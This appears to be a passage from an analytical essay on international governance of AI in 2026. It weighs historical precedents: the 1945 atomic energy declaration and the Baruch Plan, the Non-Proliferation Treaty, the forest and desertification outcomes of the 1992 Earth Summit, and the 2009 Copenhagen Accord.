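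The evidence therefore supports only a coincidence in time. Showing that the rule prevented an agreement between the two countries would require a proposal from before 16 November that one side then weakened or withdrew, and none of these accounts describes one. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains Xi's warmth differently. She thinks China needs to stop a "spiral" of export controls and sees Trump as its best option for doing so. If she is right, the rule may even have made Xi friendlier, without making either side more willing to accept limits on AI.

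The rule could still affect later talks. Comparing safety tests reveals something about what each side's models can do. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Hearing that just after China lost access to rented chips, a Chinese official has some reason to suspect that the Americans want to compare tests to find out how far behind China is.

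### The nuclear precedent from Geneva

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three leaders repeated a statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in Geneva in November 1985: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases to check.

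A binding treaty followed two years after Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the danger, but their governments had started negotiating before then. The two governments first held talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. In January 1985 their foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, agreed on new negotiations about nuclear and space weapons. They set the subject, aim and format, with one delegation from each side divided into three groups. Talks opened in March, eight months before Reagan and Gorbachev met.

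The two leaders in Geneva added political support and some direction. In the same statement, they called for early progress in the talks and identified areas of common ground, including an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The negotiators could act on that at once because they already had delegations, drafts and a meeting room. American and Chinese officials who heard Bessent's account of Shenzhen had no existing negotiation in which to act on it.

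A dispute over technology also delayed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev wanted limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles, partly from space. In Reykjavik in October 1986, the two leaders came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons but failed because of this dispute. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, and the treaty was ready by the end of the year. American and Chinese officials could similarly negotiate on AI safety separately from chip controls. These issues would be harder to separate than those in 1987, because companies use the chips in dispute to build the AI models.

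The sentence has had little effect on its own. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and its leaders made nuclear threats during the war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

In the Shenzhen statement, which Gândul (2026) prints in Romanian, the three leaders promised that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They named no delegations, set no date and did not include cuts to their own arsenals among the topics. The dialogue would still be a change for China, which has long refused three-way arms control talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

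The statement has four points, and the others concern UN reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court. None of them mentions AI. Trump and Xi had met earlier that day and, if Bessent is right, had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Such a rule would matter most for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the statement with Putin was an obvious place to write it down.

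## The atomic energy declaration of 1945

On 15 November 1945, three months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada issued a declaration on atomic energy. They got much further than the leaders who discussed AI in 2026. Within ten weeks, the UN General Assembly had set up a commission to draw up proposals. Ten of its twelve members backed a plan for international control, but the plan never became a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which of them should make the first concession.

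### What the three leaders agreed

Harry Truman read the declaration aloud to reporters in his office, with Clement Attlee and William Mackenzie King sitting beside him, according to the Truman Library's transcript (1945). The three leaders recognised that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of it. They also admitted that no safeguards could be guaranteed to stop a country bent on aggression from building one.

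The leaders represented the countries that possessed the essential knowledge. They would share basic science with any country that did the same, but would keep the industrial know-how to themselves for the time being, because largely the same methods are used for power and for bombs. They were prepared to share that know-how with other UN members, on a reciprocal basis, as soon as "effective enforceable safeguards" existed.

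The three leaders, like those who signed the Call for Control in 2026, had no power to instruct the UN. But they asked for a UN commission "at the earliest practicable date" and listed the proposals it should make. They also suggested that the commission first work on exchanges of scientists and scientific information, then on a survey of the world's raw materials.

### A mandate in ten weeks

The Soviet Union had not signed the declaration, so the next step was to bring it in. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow from 16 to 26 December and agreed on a draft UN resolution. They invited France, China and Canada to co-sponsor it, according to a copy of their communiqué telegraphed to General MacArthur in Tokyo, the National Diet Library's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945). During the talks, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, accepted a Soviet request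 that the commission report to the Security Council, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945).

The General Assembly adopted the text on 24 January 1946 as its first resolution, with 47 votes in favour, none against and four members not voting. The Soviet delegate called it "the first important act of the joint efforts of the United Nations", according to an official report in the National Library of New Zealand. In the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, member states told the new Atomic Energy Commission to make specific proposals, in almost the same words as the three leaders had used:

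- for exchanging basic scientific information between all countries for peaceful ends;
- for controlling atomic energy to the extent needed to ensure that countries use it only for peaceful purposes;
- for eliminating atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect countries that comply against those that cheat.

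The Commission had an assigned subject and whatever staff it needed, and its members were the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada. The Assembly told it to work with "the utmost despatch" but set no deadline and did not say whether its proposals should lead to a treaty.

The foreign ministers had also dropped the leaders' suggestion about which stages of the Commission's work should come first, though they kept the principle that it should proceed by stages, each building confidence for the next. Their list included both disarmament and safeguards but didn't say which should come first. This probably made it easier to get the Soviet Union's vote, but it left the Commission to settle the hardest question.

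### Inspection first or disarmament first

The American proposal began with a committee that Byrnes set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee relied on five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the bomb. In March they completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

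The consultants thought inspecting national plants was unlikely to work. A country could run a legal nuclear programme and secretly divert material from it, and inspectors would have to work out what it intended. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority should own all the material that could be used to make bombs and release small amounts for peaceful use. If only the authority could legally run dangerous plants, inspectors would only have to find out whether anyone else was running one.

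The authority would need American knowledge to do this. In *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer et al., 1946), the consultants acknowledged that passing on any of this knowledge could speed up a rival's work on the bomb.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran presidential adviser, to present the American position. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order of the steps.

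| Question | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What comes first? | A treaty that creates the authority, with control and punishments in operation | A convention that bans the use, production and storage of atomic weapons |
| When do existing bombs go? | After the control system is working; no date | Within three months of the convention's entry into force |
| Who inspects? | The authority, which surveys uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks | Left to a committee, which would study methods of policing |
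| Who holds the knowledge meanwhile? | The United States, which explains its proposals but discloses more only after ratification, in stages | A second committee works on sharing it, including industrial methods |
| Who punishes violators? | The authority's members, under the treaty and without a veto | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council, where the veto remains |

The American column follows Baruch's speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Soviet column draws on a cable that the Australian Delegation to the United Nations sent home the day Gromyko presented the Soviet text, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), and on the text itself, which he later read out in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948).

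Each side asked the other to take the larger risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, with no system to detect a secret Soviet programme. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945.

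Baruch argued that bans without guarantees had failed before and that nobody would trust another. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a debate in the Security Council. The United States was also cautious because it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

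Gromyko replied in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he said the Americans wanted to preserve a monopoly and were postponing the ban indefinitely by making it wait for a complete control system. He later added that countries could break any treaty, so the risk of cheating was no reason to reject this one.

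Gromyko had a good point about delay, because Baruch offered stages but no dates. Gromyko's point about cheating was weaker. Countries that lose money when a partner breaks a trade agreement can retaliate later, but a country that secretly kept its atomic bombs after everyone else had destroyed theirs could have threatened them all.

The Soviet position shifted between 1946 and 1948. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on Stalin's papers. In 1948 the Soviet delegation offered to bring a ban and a control convention into force simultaneously.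 That removed much of the dispute over which should come first, but the two sides still disagreed about international ownership, the veto and how far inspectors could go.

### The vote and the end of the Commission

The Commission voted on its report, which included Baruch's proposals, on 30 December 1946, according to a US government chronology hosted by ICAAD, a human rights group. OSTI gives the date as 31 December. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council did not adopt the plan.

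Byrnes's concession in Moscow had therefore given the Soviet government control over the result. But the concession probably made little difference, since no UN body could have made the Soviet Union ratify a treaty, and a control system that left the Soviets out would have been nearly useless to the Americans.

Talks continued without much purpose. By 1948 a majority of the Commission supported an American proposal to suspend its work, over the objections of the Ukrainian delegate at the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the Commission and gave its work to a new one that also covered conventional arms.

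### Could the plan have been accepted?

Historians disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Baruch. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes one of his additions to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan as "onerous". Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the demand for swift and sure punishment was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. On this view, a more patient negotiator with the original plan might have had a chance of winning Soviet agreement.

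Holloway is more doubtful. He argues that the care Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took over their position does not mean that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, which gave them a good reason to propose a sensible alternative even if they did not believe in it. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

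Others put the responsibility on both governments. Barton Bernstein, an American historian, argued in 1974 that neither was prepared to take the risks the other required. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They cite mistrust growing since early 1945 and conflicting interests around the world, and conclude that by mid-1946, about when Baruch spoke, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

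The case against a missed opportunity seems stronger. Gromyko's recollection is late and may be coloured by hindsight, but Stalin's programme had started before anyone offered him a plan, and the veto was only one obstacle. A gentler proposal might still have kept the talks going. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted an early American concession, such as a halt to bomb production, because Truman never offered one.

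### How the United States cut off Britain

The allies also argued about access. Britain had transferred expertise from its own bomb project to the American one during the war, and Attlee expected the exchange to continue. On 16 November 1945, the day after the public declaration, Attlee, Truman and Mackenzie King initialled a short memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy".

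Within six months they were arguing about what this meant. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reported that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King to take a strong line on the wording. In a message to Truman, Attlee recalled their wartime understandings and rejected the idea that the partnership should end, according to NonproArchive's *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023).

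Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act prohibited exchanging information with any other country about the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. The three leaders had set almost the same condition in their declaration, but Attlee had presumably not expected it to apply to Britain.

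The restriction delayed Britain, an ally, but did not stop it from building a bomb. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own and tested it in 1952. Congress relaxed the law for Britain in 1958, after the British had also tested a hydrogen bomb and needed access less.

### Access in exchange for safeguards

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb and other countries were starting nuclear research, so secrecy was protecting less and less. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower told the General Assembly that governments with nuclear material should give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. His proposal started the programme known as Atoms for Peace.

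Eisenhower did not make his offer depend on disarmament. The Soviet Union at first wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons, as it had in 1946, but it later joined the talks without one. The IAEA, to which Støre compared the proposed AI institution in 2026, was founded in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help for weapons. It never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described.

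These checks covered only part of what a country did, so governments wanted a broader agreement. In 1965 the General Assembly called on an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva to negotiate a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the same main result, which was to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Three of its articles contain the exchange:

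- **Article II:** countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** those countries accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and suppliers may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to them only under safeguards.
- **Article IV:** all parties have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

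The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was close to what Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King had offered in 1945, when they promised to share industrial know-how in return for enforceable safeguards. Under the treaty, however, a country could get nuclear technology once it accepted inspection, without waiting for a worldwide control system. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. In Article VI, all parties promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline.

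Nearly every country has joined the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The exchange also carries a risk that the three leaders had foreseen, since the technology for power can help a country make a bomb. In its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) traces this tension between energy and security back to the 1945 declaration and calls it unresolved. Leaders made further pledges to secure nuclear material at four summits between 2010 and 2016.

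A similar exchange for AI would be harder to check. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records, but they couldn't weigh copies of an AI model. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI and knowledge of it is much more widespread. Advanced chips are probably the closest equivalent to uranium, because inspectors could count them and governments already restrict their export.

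## Forests and desertification at the 1992 Earth Summit

The UN Conference on Environment and Development, better known as the Earth Summit, took place in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. More than 100 heads of state and government attended, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Governments signed the climate convention there. On forests, they agreed principles with no legal force and arranged no treaty talks. But on desertification, the degradation of farmland and pasture in dry regions, they asked the UN General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee with a deadline of June 1994, which the committee met.

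The same governments made both decisions in the same two weeks, so this is a better comparison than most in diplomacy. It is still imperfect, because some countries had much more to lose from a forest treaty than from a desertification treaty.

### Who wanted a forest treaty

The demand for a global forest convention came from rich countries. At their Houston summit in July 1990, the G7 leaders said they were ready to negotiate one and wanted it finished by 1992. Deforestation had become a popular cause in their countries, especially after the Amazon fires of 1988 and the murder that year of Chico Mendes, a Brazilian rubber tapper who campaigned to protect the forest.

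President George H. W. Bush had another reason to want a forest treaty, which let him keep some green credentials while he resisted action on carbon emissions in Houston, according to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*. De Campos Mello (1993) writes in *North-South Conflicts and Power Distribution in UNCED Negotiations* that even European governments suspected the Americans of stressing tropical forests to avoid precise commitments on climate.

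At the first preparatory meeting, in August 1990, FAO proposed a forest convention, and Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia led forest countries in opposing it. In March 1991 the United States suggested a separate intergovernmental panel on forests. The Group of 77 (G77), the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, refused because its members wanted to keep forests on the same agenda as aid and technology, so they could use one subject to bargain over the others. Governments then agreed to draft only non-binding principles. The G7 had lost the treaty it wanted fifteen months before the Rio summit, though it could still hope for a promise to negotiate one later.

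### Sovereignty, timber and money

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, compared forests to crude oil, arguing that nobody proposed to treat oil as a global resource even though industrial countries depended on it. Malaysia's negotiator, Ting Wen Lian, accused rich countries of using forests to draw attention away from their own pollution. The Los Angeles Times' *Earth Summit’s Forest Treaty Is Pruned Back* reports that Malaysia and India thought rich countries were in no position to dictate to others because they had cut down much of their own forest.

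These governments also had material interests. Malaysia was the largest exporter of tropical timber, and Ting hinted that some of the treaty's strongest supporters sold timber from temperate forests and might gain from limits on their competitors. In India, hundreds of millions of people relied on wood for fuel.

The G77 also argued that if forests served the whole world by absorbing carbon, the world should compensate the countries that left them standing. Its members asked for new money on top of existing aid, and for technology on preferential terms. Rich countries rejected compensation, and ministers deleted it from the text in Rio. The rich countries accepted a sentence on new and additional resources, without a figure, and another on technology transfer on favourable terms "as mutually agreed", which allows a supplier to refuse.

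It is hard to tell whether more money would have secured a treaty. De Campos Mello points out that leaving the treaty question unsettled was useful to forest countries, because they could keep using it to bargain. Some might have agreed for a high enough price. Malaysia earned so much from logging that it probably would have refused any sum donors were likely to offer.

### One night's work on the wording

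According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992), a record of the talks, the draft principles reached Rio with 73 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. After a week of argument, the subject went to Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister. On 11 June he gathered 18 countries, 11 of them represented by ministers, for a meeting that ran from ten in the evening until about three in the morning.

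The treaty question came up in Agenda 21, the summit's non-binding programme of action. India Environment Portal's *The offending paragraph.... and how it got modified* (1992) shows that the draft offered two alternatives, to "develop appropriate international cooperation" or to "negotiate an appropriate legal instrument". The ministers chose neither and agreed that governments would consider "the need for and the feasibility of" all kinds of agreed arrangements. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that Malaysia could report at home that it had resisted a treaty, while industrial countries could report a small step towards one.

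Like the September 2026 request to "explore" an international institution for AI, this wording obliged nobody to start a negotiation.

The United Nations (1992) published the forest text under a title that begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles for a global consensus". The wording reflects the dispute over whether the text should be legally binding.

### How African governments got their mandate

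African governments had much less bargaining power on desertification. De Campos Mello observes that Europe needed North African countries to help clean up the Mediterranean but did not need them to stop their own land from degrading. A non-binding plan of action from 1977 had collapsed for lack of funds. By March 1992 African delegates were pressing for a binding treaty, according to IPS's *Africans Call for Treaty on Desertification* (1992).

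The African governments that wanted a desertification treaty did not have the full support of their G77 allies. G77 ministers left desertification out of their communiqué in April 1992, fearing that the United States would offer Africa a treaty in return for support on forests. The omission alienated many African governments, according to *Africa had several tense moments before it could get the desertification convention*, an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The article reports that the Americans did try such an offer in Rio, and that it began to divide Africa. Gabon, which is heavily forested, said it would put its own interests before African solidarity. Senegal, which badly wanted a desertification treaty, said it had nothing against the forest principles.

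The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not mention an offer. It reports that the United States first opposed a desertification convention, then changed its mind during consultations led by Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the main committee. Portugal, speaking for the European Community, then said the Community could not accept the compromise because desertification was a regional problem. Other delegates were angry because the Community had not raised this objection in the consultations. Koh adjourned the meeting for 45 minutes, and Portugal gave way.

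African governments seem to have given up very little to get negotiations on desertification. Three months later, Down To Earth's *North deserts initiative on desertification* still described American and European support as a bargaining chip for a forest agreement. If so, the tactic failed, because the forest text contained no promise of a treaty. The African governments' main concession was to accept negotiations without a commitment from donors to any particular sum, so donors could settle the question of funding later.

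### From resolution 47/188 to the convention

Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia quickly presented a draft resolution, and the African group approved it by the end of October 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The African governments kept the draft procedural and left the detailed terms of reference until the negotiating committee existed, which gave opponents less to object to. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 47/188, *Establishment of an intergovernmental negotiating committee* (1992).

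Delegates adopted the desertification convention in Paris in June 1994, after thirteen months of work and five two-week sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 1994* (1994). Many observers had expected little from the Rio recommendation, which the International Institute for Environment and Development, a London research group, had called a "sop" to Africa and "surely a non-starter". The convention came into force in December 1996, and nearly every country has joined.

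Under the convention, affected developing countries must prepare national action programmes that identify the causes of desertification and set out measures against it. Developed countries must support them. The convention gives priority to Africa but also has annexes for Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the northern Mediterranean. Najam (2004) found in *Dynamics of the Southern Collective* that developing countries bargained unusually hard with one another over the text.

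The sceptics were wrong about the treaty but largely right about the money. Bo Kjellén, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the negotiations, acknowledged disappointment that the financial provisions were imprecise, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 October 1994* (1994). Governments created a "global mechanism" to help direct money to dry regions but did not give it a large fund of its own. In *Justice in Global Environmental Negotiations*, Kjellén (2006) noted that many observers admired the convention's fair procedure, but that its potential to distribute resources more fairly seemed unrealised.

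### Forests from 1995 to Glasgow

Governments went on discussing forests for years without giving anyone a mandate to write a treaty.

| Date | Body or text | What happened to the treaty question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–1997 | Intergovernmental Panel on Forests | The panel finished without settling it |
| 1997–2000 | Intergovernmental Forum on Forests | Governments sought a consensus and passed the question to a new body |
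| From 2000 | United Nations Forum on Forests | Members had five years to consider recommending a mandate for a legal framework, and could not agree |
| 2007 | Non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests | Governments adopted voluntary objectives, including an end to the net loss of forest cover and more aid |
| 2021 | Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests and Land Use | Leaders set a target for 2030 and did not propose treaty talks |

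By 1997 some governments had changed sides, with Malaysia now favouring a convention and the United States opposing one. At the UN's five-year review of Rio that June, the chairs proposed that governments "work towards consensus" on arrangements "including a legally binding instrument", according to India Environment Portal. Brazil and India still resisted. The main forest countries and the main donors never all wanted a treaty at the same time.

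The Glasgow declaration, which leaders issued at the November 2021 climate conference, resembles the AI texts of 2026 in form. More than 140 countries eventually endorsed it, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, though not India. They committed to "working collectively to halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030". The declaration did include a deadline, and donors announced $12 billion in public money for forests over five years, but the leaders set no national quotas or penalties. Within days, Indonesia's environment minister said it would be unfair to force her country to reach zero deforestation by 2030.

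Deforestation has slowed since Rio but remains far from the Glasgow target. In its 2025 global assessment, FAO estimated that the world lost 10.9 million hectares a year to deforestation between 2015 and 2025, down from 17.6 million in the 1990s. The Forest Declaration Assessment, published by a coalition of research and campaign groups, put the loss in 2024 at 8.1 million hectares. The two estimates use different methods, so the lower one does not show a recent fall. According to the coalition, the 2024 figure was 63% above the level consistent with steady progress towards the 2030 target, and the rate had hardly changed since the start of the decade.

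National policy produced the most impressive progress. Brazil cut annual forest clearing in its Amazon region by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, using satellite monitoring, new protected areas and stricter law enforcement. Clearing rose again when enforcement weakened, then fell by about half between 2022 and 2025 after a new government restored enforcement.

The EU has also tried to apply pressure by setting a condition for access to its market, as Macron suggested for AI in 2026. Under a 2023 law, companies may not sell products such as beef, soya, palm oil and timber there if producers cleared forest for them after 2020. The 1992 forest principles had discouraged such unilateral trade restrictions, and exporting countries objected strongly to the law. The EU has postponed the law's start more than once.

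### Did the mandate cause the agreement?

A third case at Rio was a dispute between Canada and the European Community over fish stocks that move between national waters and the high seas. In Agenda 21, governments called for a UN conference on these stocks, and in 1995 that conference adopted a binding agreement. Rio therefore led to two new negotiations, on desertification and fish, that each produced a treaty within about three years, but it led to no negotiation or treaty on forests.

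That is weaker evidence for mandates than it looks, since the missing mandate on forests was mainly a symptom of disagreement. Governments withheld it because the countries with the forests objected to a treaty. If the General Assembly had outvoted those countries and set up a committee anyway, they could have stalled it or refused to join the result. A convention on tropical forests without Brazil, Malaysia and India would have protected few of the trees that its supporters were worried about.

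Desertification gives more support to the idea that a mandate has an effect of its own. The European Community had opposed in open committee the idea of a convention, and the donors' enthusiasm was doubtful even after Rio. Yet once there was a committee and a deadline, these governments took part and finished a text on time. They might never have done so if Rio had only promised to keep considering the matter. The mandate did not settle the dispute over money, however, and the negotiators covered it with vague wording.

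A mandate therefore seems able to turn weak support into a treaty when no powerful government strongly objects, but it can do little about a government that controls the resource and does not want limits on it. For frontier AI, the United States and China are in roughly the position of the forest countries. A UN mandate to help poorer countries test AI would be more like the mandate on desertification. Governments could probably get it sooner than a mandate to restrict frontier models, and they would argue later about who pays.

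### What changed on the ground

The desertification convention is binding, but there is little evidence that it has achieved more than the voluntary texts on forests. Its secretariat estimated from national reports that the degraded share of the world's land rose from 11.3% in 2015 to 15.5% in 2019. Meanwhile, deforestation slowed without a treaty.

This comparison is rough. Satellites can detect a cleared forest fairly reliably, but experts still dispute the extent and causes of desertification, as Castillo Sánchez explains in *Science and policy to combat desertification*. In 1992 the Swedish geographer Ulf Hellden was already warning that the few satellite studies had not found that the Sahara was growing steadily. Drought and climate change also degrade land regardless of what governments do, and nobody knows how much worse the figures would be without the convention.

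The 1977 plan to combat desertification was voluntary and failed for lack of money. The 1994 convention was binding, but its supporters were soon complaining about money too. It required rich countries to "support" poorer ones but set no amount, so the duty was easy to satisfy. The Indian environmentalist Sunita Narain still called the convention "a sop", a treaty that rich countries neither understood nor believed in (Narain 2019, in *Desertification*).

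The convention has given African governments much more than the 1977 plan did: a permanent secretariat, regular reports and a conference at which they can press donors. But their influence over donors is limited. Canada withdrew in 2013, complaining that too little of the money reached programmes on the ground, and rejoined a few years later under a different government.

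## The Copenhagen Accord of 2009

The negotiators preparing for the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 had a mandate and a deadline, as the desertification negotiators had, but they failed to produce a treaty. About 25 leaders and ministers then wrote a short political text themselves, the Copenhagen Accord. The accord was not legally binding, and the conference did not adopt it. Yet six years later, governments put much of its design into a treaty, the Paris Agreement.

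### How leaders came to write the text

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions by an average of 5.2% from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States never ratified the protocol. In Bali in December 2007, governments gave themselves two years to agree on what should come next. One working group was already discussing new Kyoto targets, and governments set up a second to discuss action by all countries. They asked it for an "agreed outcome" by the Copenhagen conference but didn't say whether that should be a treaty.

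Both groups got stuck on the same dispute. Developing countries wanted rich ones to accept new Kyoto targets first, while rich countries wanted a deal that also covered the United States and the large developing economies. The second group's draft grew to nearly 200 pages with thousands of brackets, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). During the autumn it also became clear that the US Congress would not pass a climate bill in time. *Copenhagen and the Consequences* notes that this damaged the chances of a binding treaty.

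The Danish hosts tried to rescue the talks with shorter texts of their own. Many developing countries objected that only the negotiators' drafts were legitimate, and the argument took up a whole day of the second week. By then, close to 115 leaders were arriving. At three in the morning on Friday 18 December, the last scheduled day, most of the drafting groups reported little progress.

Later that day, about 25 leaders and ministers met in a small conference room. Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter, writing for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reconstructed part of the meeting from accidental recordings. Barack Obama, Angela Merkel, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy attended, as did Ethiopia's Meles Zenawi, representing Africa. China's premier, Wen Jiabao, sent a deputy foreign minister, He Yafei, in his place, and He repeatedly asked for breaks to consult Wen.

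The draft still had an X and a Y in place of the percentage cuts for 2020. Merkel wanted the numbers filled in, along with a goal of halving global emissions by 2050. China's He Yafei refused the 2050 goal, and an Indian delegate objected to "prejudging" the options. "Then you don't want legally binding!" Merkel replied. Obama suggested trying to resolve the numbers outside the meeting. That evening he joined Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa in another room, where they settled the text without the Europeans. None of these five countries had a Kyoto target, as World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009) notes.

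Physics Today's *How and why did China wreck the COP15 climate deal* quotes an opinion piece in which one attendee put the blame entirely on China. The recordings support only part of this. China did refuse the numbers, but India backed the refusal, and Obama was willing to leave them out. He had little to offer in return, because he didn't have the support in Congress that a binding US target would have needed.

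### Pledges, money and a missing deadline

The *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), published by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), is under three pages long without its appendices. The leaders agreed that deep cuts in emissions were needed to keep the rise in global temperature below 2 °C. They also asked for a review by 2015 that would consider a stricter limit of 1.5 °C, which small island states wanted.

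The leaders let each developed country choose its own emissions target for 2020 and each developing country its own actions, rather than dividing the necessary cuts among them. Governments would enter their targets and actions in two blank tables in the appendices and send them to the secretariat by 31 January 2010. The least developed countries and small islands could take part voluntarily. The six-week deadline made it easy to see who had submitted something.

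The leaders were more specific about money. Developed countries promised "new and additional" resources approaching $30 billion for 2010 to 2012. They also committed to a goal of jointly mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020, provided developing countries took meaningful action and were transparent about it. Reuters' *Factbox* lists short-term pledges from the EU, Japan and the United States totalling about $25 billion.

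In the accord's single paragraph on technology, the leaders decided to establish a Technology Mechanism to speed up the development and transfer of clean technology, but they gave it no budget and didn't mention patents. The official negotiators had got further, agreeing on an executive committee and a technology centre but leaving intellectual property and other questions open.

The leaders also removed a deadline for a binding treaty. DeMelle's *LEAKED final draft of Copenhagen treaty declaration* reprints in full a draft from that Friday, which expressed "firm resolve to adopt one or more legal instruments" by the next annual conference, in Mexico in 2010, and included an instruction to the two working groups to negotiate them. Obama had endorsed that goal, according to Scientific American's *Copenhagen accord emerges*, but the leaders dropped both passages from the final text. The conference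 separately extended the working groups for another year, so the talks still had a negotiating body and an end date, but governments had again left open whether the result should be legally binding.

### Why the conference only took note

The closing session began at three on Saturday morning. Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had taken over as chair three days earlier, presented the text and gave delegations an hour to read it. Many had already seen it online, because Obama had announced the deal before leaving for Washington.

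Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Tuvalu objected to the Accord. Some complained mainly that a small group had bypassed the formal talks. Daniel Bodansky, an international lawyer, reports in ASIL's *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* that opponents called this a "coup d'état" against the United Nations. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, also thought the content far too weak. Its delegate said his country was being offered money to betray its people, and that "our future is not for sale". Other vulnerable countries disagreed. The Maldives pleaded with the objectors not to block the document, and the spokespersons for the small islands, the least developed countries and the African Group all supported it.

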